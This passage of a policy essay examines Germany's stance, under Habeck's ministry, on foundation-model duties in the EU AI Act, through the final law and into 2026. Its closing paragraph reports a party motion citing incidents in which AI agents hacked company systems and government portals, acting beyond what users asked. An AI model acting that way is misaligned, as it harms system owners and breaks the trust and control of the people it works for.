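Most of the public criticism targeted governments. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November 2023, warning that without coverage of foundation models "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure" (quoted by Bareis).

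Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, said France, Germany and Italy must not undermine the law by "bowing to the tech industry's claims", according to the Italian news agency ANSA. She said the choice between innovation and regulation was a false one that companies had promoted for years to avoid binding rules, and urged the three governments to stop delaying the talks. Her examples of harm were mass surveillance, policing, welfare distribution and border control. These are uses of AI, which the law would still have covered under the joint paper's proposal, so they are a better argument for the AI Act as a whole than for duties on foundation models. Her objection that a handful of companies were trying to set the terms of the law was stronger.

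Authors and translators wrote to Habeck by name, but as one of several politicians responsible. Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung* addressed Scholz, Habeck and Wissing and expressed great dismay at Germany's new position. The network represents 15 associations with 16,500 members in the German-speaking book trade, where Habeck had once made his living. Its members had a direct interest in the outcome because the joint paper's examples of model card contents did not include the copyright summary that the Parliament wanted. The online version, Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation #AIACT* (2023), collected 4,265 signatures against a target of 50,000. A wider alliance wrote to the same three politicians and to Buschmann on 26 January 2024, in *Offener Brief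 der Kultur-, Kreativ- und Medienwirtschaft* (2024).

Habeck personally drew little criticism, and apart from the objections that speakers raised to his arguments in Jena, it came mainly from Corporate Europe Observatory. Bram Vranken, a researcher there, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Habeck had "sounded like a tech spokesperson" after the Rome meeting, and the organisation repeated the phrase in March. Vranken cited Habeck's call for innovation-friendly regulation and his emphasis on the risk-based approach, which he called a Big Tech talking point. That description is unfair as it stands, because the Commission had designed the whole law around that approach. However, technology companies did use it to argue against duties on models, and Habeck's argument was close to theirs.

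In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was to invest €15 million. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had already been in preparation during the negotiations, since people involved had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end. Green members of the European Parliament then asked the commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its lobbying, a request that did not concern Habeck, a fellow Green.

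### Industry's response

Besides the two start-ups, business associations had been pressing for lighter rules since the summer. In *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), published in June, companies and associations asked legislators to revise the draft but accepted the need for proportionate regulation. Table.Media reported on 17 November, the day before the joint paper, that the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. Bitkom backed the joint paper and, like the European AI Forum, rejected model size as a measure of risk.

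DigitalEurope, which represents the digital industry in Brussels, published its *Joint statement* (2023) with national associations on 23 November. The groups supported the member states' moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency standards. They warned that bringing a single AI product to market under the AI Act could cost a company with 50 employees well over €300,000. But that figure is for finished products, and the joint paper kept the rules for those.

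The German AI Association, which has more than 400 members, took a more qualified view. In its statement of 30 November (German AI Association, 2023), it agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications, and it opposed tiers based on computing power. It also opposed new copyright rules, which put it at odds with the authors. But it shared Hacker's and Bareis's concern for companies further down the supply chain, and wanted the law to list clear minimum requirements for model developers.

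The association argued that a company building, say, a medical product on a poorly documented model may be liable for harm it could not have predicted. Such a company would either avoid the technology or buy from a developer rich enough to promise to cover its legal costs, and European developers would lose customers to their largest competitors. This argument is awkward for Habeck because it suggests that exempting developers could strengthen the American companies he wanted Europe to challenge.

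The association therefore supported the spirit of a compromise from the Commission, which would require developers to give information to the companies using their models. Fortune (2023) called that text "weak sauce" compared with what the Parliament wanted. By late January 2024, when the German government's approval of the final law was in doubt, the association was more worried about having no law at all. In a statement under its German name (KI Bundesverband, 2024), it criticised the law's definition of AI but warned that if the law failed, ordinary companies could be left uncertain for months about introducing AI products.

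## The compromise, Germany's approval and what followed, December 2023 to December 2026

The negotiators opened the fifth trilogue on 6 December 2023 and reached a political agreement on the whole law on 8 December, after a session that the chair of the Bundestag's digital committee said lasted 38 hours. They adopted the two-tier approach that Germany, France and Italy had rejected three weeks earlier, and gave codes a large role in applying the rules to models. Habeck's ministry soon presented the outcome as close to what Germany had wanted.

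### The duties in the final law

The final law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and deals with them in Articles 51 to 56. Under Article 53, every developer of such a model has to:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office, a new supervisory body inside the Commission
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products
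- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not supply the documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk".

That label depends on what the law calls high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* says the law presumes a model has them once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The criteria, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy. Because a developer can contest the presumption, the rule partly answers the European AI Forum's objection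 that computation is a poor measure of risk.

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, protect their models against theft and tampering, and evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine the developer of any general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

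Few companies were near the threshold in December 2023. On 13 December, Franziska Brantner, a Green and a parliamentary state secretary in Habeck's ministry, told the digital committee that, from what she had heard, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini would exceed it, and she named no European model (Bundestag, *Protokoll der 54. Sitzung*, 2023).

### What Germany won and lost

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law |
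|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Codes of conduct, with model cards as the only compulsory element | Binding duties for every developer |
| Tiers | None | Stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| Information | A published model card | Documentation for the AI Office and for companies using the model, plus a public summary of training content |
| Copyright | Not among the examples of what a card should contain | A compliance policy |
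| Testing | Red-teaming and bias results as examples of what a card should contain | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports for models with systemic risk |
| Role of codes | A substitute for statutory duties | A way to show compliance with statutory duties |
| Sanctions | None at first, possible later | Fines |

Brantner told the committee that Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law altogether. She said it had wanted smaller developers to apply the rules through codes of practice, and that the negotiators had adopted this part. When a Christian Democrat complained about bureaucracy, she answered that the transparency duties, with codes first and technical standards later, were "exactly the proposal we made".

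This is a generous reading of the joint paper. The three governments had not proposed separate treatment for smaller developers, and had rejected tiers. Their codes would also have replaced statutory duties. Under the final law, a developer that ignores a code of practice still has to meet the duties, and for models with systemic risk it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

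Reinhard Brandl, the opposition member who had raised Europe's shortage of models in November, suggested to the officials that most of the paper was missing from the result. Brantner disagreed, saying the paper had made "a very noticeable difference" compared with the Parliament's and Council's starting positions. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry made the narrower claim that the initiative had left models less regulated than the Parliament had originally intended.

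The final law is lighter than the Parliament's text. Ordinary developers don't have to check their datasets for bias, run a quality management system or register their models in an EU database. But the Spanish presidency had already proposed light duties for most models in October, before the joint paper. The governments can more plausibly claim credit for later changes. The October plan would have made every developer report the results of internal red-teaming, and would have opened the most capable models to vetted outside testers. The final law requires neither in that form. The joint paper may have helped bring this about, though the Commission was also writing compromises in those weeks.

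Brantner was especially pleased that the law regulated products rather than research and development. The Parliament had proposed duties only for models that a developer wanted to put on the market, so this was a limited victory. She also welcomed the transparency duties because small companies would be liable for their high-risk products and needed information about the underlying model. Critics such as Hacker and Bareis had used the same argument against the joint paper.

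Brandl also asked who had written the paper. Brantner first answered, "Well, France, Germany and Italy." When he pressed her, she said the economy ministers' meeting in Rome had prompted a common position, which the German government had then worked on jointly. Meyer-Cabri added that the paper belonged to the whole government, not to one ministry. Habeck was one of the three ministers in Rome, so these answers connect him to the paper more directly than its text does, but they do not show that he wrote or edited any of it.

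### A hypothetical developer under both sets of rules

Suppose a German start-up trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide text. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about one twenty-fourth of the systemic-risk threshold. The start-up could train the same model on more than 20 trillion tokens before crossing it. The model would still very probably count as general-purpose, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative minimum of 10²³ operations for models that generate language, images or video, according to SAIG, an online guide to the law.

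Under the joint paper, the start-up would have published a model card covering the model's size, uses, limits and test results. If it had published nothing, an authority might have named it publicly, but it would have faced no sanction at first.

Under the law, it must prepare documentation for the AI Office, inform its business customers, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. It can be fined if it does not. It has no duty to look for systemic risks or report serious incidents, unless the Commission designates the model for other reasons. If it releases the model under an open-source licence, only the copyright duties and the training summary remain.

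The law is therefore stricter for this start-up than the joint paper's proposal, mainly because of copyright and enforcement, but the difference in paperwork is modest. The joint paper might have given the public more information, because a model card with red-teaming results would have been open to everyone, while most of the documentation under Article 53 goes only to the AI Office and business customers.

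The example also weakens the case that the final rules seriously threaten small European developers. The European Commission cites an estimate that training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so a company that reaches the upper tier already has substantial funding. Andrulis still objected to the burden of compliance.

### How Germany came to approve the law

The December deal still needed the approval of the member states' ambassadors, and the German government did not immediately commit itself. Wissing told the digital committee on 13 December that he could not judge the final text, which was not yet available. He repeated that the law should regulate applications if possible, and feared that rules on a fast-moving technology would soon be outdated and drive development abroad. He denied wanting to reject the compromise.

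At the same committee meeting, Brantner was more positive. She said the result on foundation models was very close to what Germany had proposed and that the government had feared worse in the preceding weeks. She agreed with Wissing that it was better to keep negotiating than to accept a bad law. She also said the government was critical of the exemption for open-source models, which was consistent with Habeck's remarks on the security risks of open models at the British summit in November.

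The disagreement continued into late January, when the German AI Association warned that the law might fail. On 30 January the Economy and Justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Table.Media reported that Wissing had dropped his opposition, allowing the government to agree on a position. Euractiv described him as isolated in the coalition and wrote that Berlin's decision tipped the balance against France, which was still resisting parts of the text. France and Italy were far short of a blocking minority without Germany.

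The ambassadors approved the law unanimously on 2 February 2024. In *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, Marvi and Zorn (2024) said the Social Democrats' parliamentary group was relieved. Three days before the vote, the industry association Bitkom (2024) had welcomed the end of the uncertainty but said much would depend on how the authorities interpreted the rules.

This time Habeck himself commented, saying in a press release from his ministry, BMWK (2024), that the law would let Europe use the potential of AI without losing sight of the risks. "This balancing act has succeeded," he said. He promised to implement the law with lean structures, legal certainty and little red tape. He did not mention foundation models, codes or the joint paper.

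In the same release, his ministry said that codes of practice suited a fast-changing technology and that the duties on models were limited "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government". It also noted, without objecting, that particularly powerful models would face stricter conditions. Buschmann, the justice minister, praised the balance between innovation and protection and called for continued monitoring of the technology. The Parliament approved the law in March and the Council in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

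### Habeck on platforms and "tech oligarchs"

Habeck's sharpest later remarks about technology companies concerned social media. In January 2025 he was the Greens' candidate for chancellor, and Elon Musk was using his platform X to support the far-right AfD. "Hands off our democracy, Mr Musk", Habeck told *Der Spiegel*. He argued that a weak Europe served people who saw regulation as an undue limit on their power. Around that time he also called for curbs on platforms' algorithms and on "tech oligarchs".

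This can be reconciled with his 2023 position, because Habeck had always said that the law should regulate applications, and a platform's recommendation algorithm is a finished application with a known purpose and millions of users. He had also said in 2023 that Musk would be the one to benefit if rules drove out everyone else. In both cases he wanted to limit Europe's dependence on a few American owners.

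Habeck's position is harder to square with how the EU regulates platforms. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce systemic risks. In passing it, legislators accepted that size can justify duties before anyone proves a particular harm. The two-tier approach applied similar reasoning to models, and Habeck's government opposed it. He could have answered that user numbers show how widely a platform is used, whereas training computation doesn't show this for a model, though a model that thousands of companies build on also has wide reach.

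Habeck gave up his Bundestag seat in 2025 and does not appear to have returned to the question of model rules since. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Habeck* (2026) highlights three subjects from his September 2026 appearance on Caren Miosga's television programme: mockery in politics, the AfD's gains in state elections and his view of Germany from a distance.

### The rules in force

The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, and its guidelines on who had to comply followed on 18 July. The duties for models began to apply on 2 August, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but Meta refused to sign. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

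xAI's partial signature recalls Twitter's exit from the disinformation code, which Hacker had cited against self-regulation, but the consequences are different because transparency and copyright duties bind xAI whether or not it follows the code. Without the code, xAI has to show compliance another way.

Legislators had delayed the Commission's power to fine model developers until 2 August 2026. The duties therefore carried no sanctions in their first year, which made the law closer to the joint paper than its text suggests. Unlike the paper, however, the law set a date for this period to end. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

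In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law that included the AI Act. Its main AI proposal was to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. It did not change the substance of the model developers' duties in Articles 53 and 55. In 2023 Habeck and his colleagues had wanted the reverse, with firm rules for applications and provisional ones for models.

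### Aleph Alpha, Mistral and Habeck's prediction

Appearing with Aleph Alpha, Habeck had warned that Europe might end up with the best regulation and no companies. In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest language models. That September, Andrulis said a European language model was not enough of a business on its own. The company turned to software that helps businesses and public authorities use AI, including other developers' models.

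Regulation was probably not the main reason Aleph Alpha changed course. The company did so about eleven months before the model duties applied, and those duties were light for models well below the systemic-risk threshold. Andrulis blamed the economics of the business. Investors and founders plan ahead, so the prospect of regulation may have played some part, but an exemption would not have closed the gap in money and computing power between the company and its Silicon Valley rivals.

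Mistral, by contrast, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as its largest new investor. By then the model duties had been in force for a month and Mistral had signed the code. The funding round is decent evidence against the view that any binding duties would make European developers impossible to finance. However, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European business leaders that July in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years.

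Neither case properly tests Habeck's warning, because he was warning about rules closer to the Parliament's draft, and both companies developed under a lighter law that his government had helped to shape. His intervention did some good if the compromise spared Mistral costs that would have held it back, but his warning was exaggerated if Mistral would have raised the same money under the stricter rules. Mistral's growth alone can't show which is true, and it provides no evidence about firms that were never founded.

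### German politics in late 2026

How Europe can get its own AI industry remained an open question after Habeck left office. *In diesen KI-Bereichen könnte Deutschland punkten* (Bergt, 2026) reported that the government of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz held an AI summit in November 2026 to give the sector momentum, although experts advised Germany against entering a race. But Merz's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also called in October for a tax on AI revenue, according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026). In the same report, the economist Marcel Fratzscher called for more state control and warned of a "threat to our existence".

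The Greens debated AI at their party conference in Berlin in December 2026. Brantner, who had defended the compromise for Habeck's ministry, now led the party with Felix Banaszak. *Grüne wollen bei Wachstum und KI nicht auf der Bremse stehen* (Herzog and Clasmann, 2026) described the two as trying to broaden the party's appeal. The party backed €100 billion in EU spending on AI, and critics failed to attach ecological conditions (Schulze, 2026, *Grüne wollen europäischen Ausbau von künstlicher Intelligenz*). It also wanted the state to become a major customer for European AI (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen*).

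Much of Habeck's diagnosis also appears in the motion before the conference, which Schachenmayr's *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03* reproduces alongside a proposed amendment on data centres. According to the motion, Europe has treated digital change as a matter for regulation, "for good reasons", while investing far too little in its own technology. The motion proposes public money as the remedy and does not suggest that lighter duties for developers would help.

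The document extended responsibility to everyone who develops, offers or uses AI systems. It also cited repeated incidents in which AI agents had hacked company systems and government portals, and described AI today as "not a neutral technology". Habeck had compared AI to electricity, a neutral technology whose danger lies in what people choose to do with it. That comparison is hard to apply to such incidents, because an agent may do something its user never asked for.
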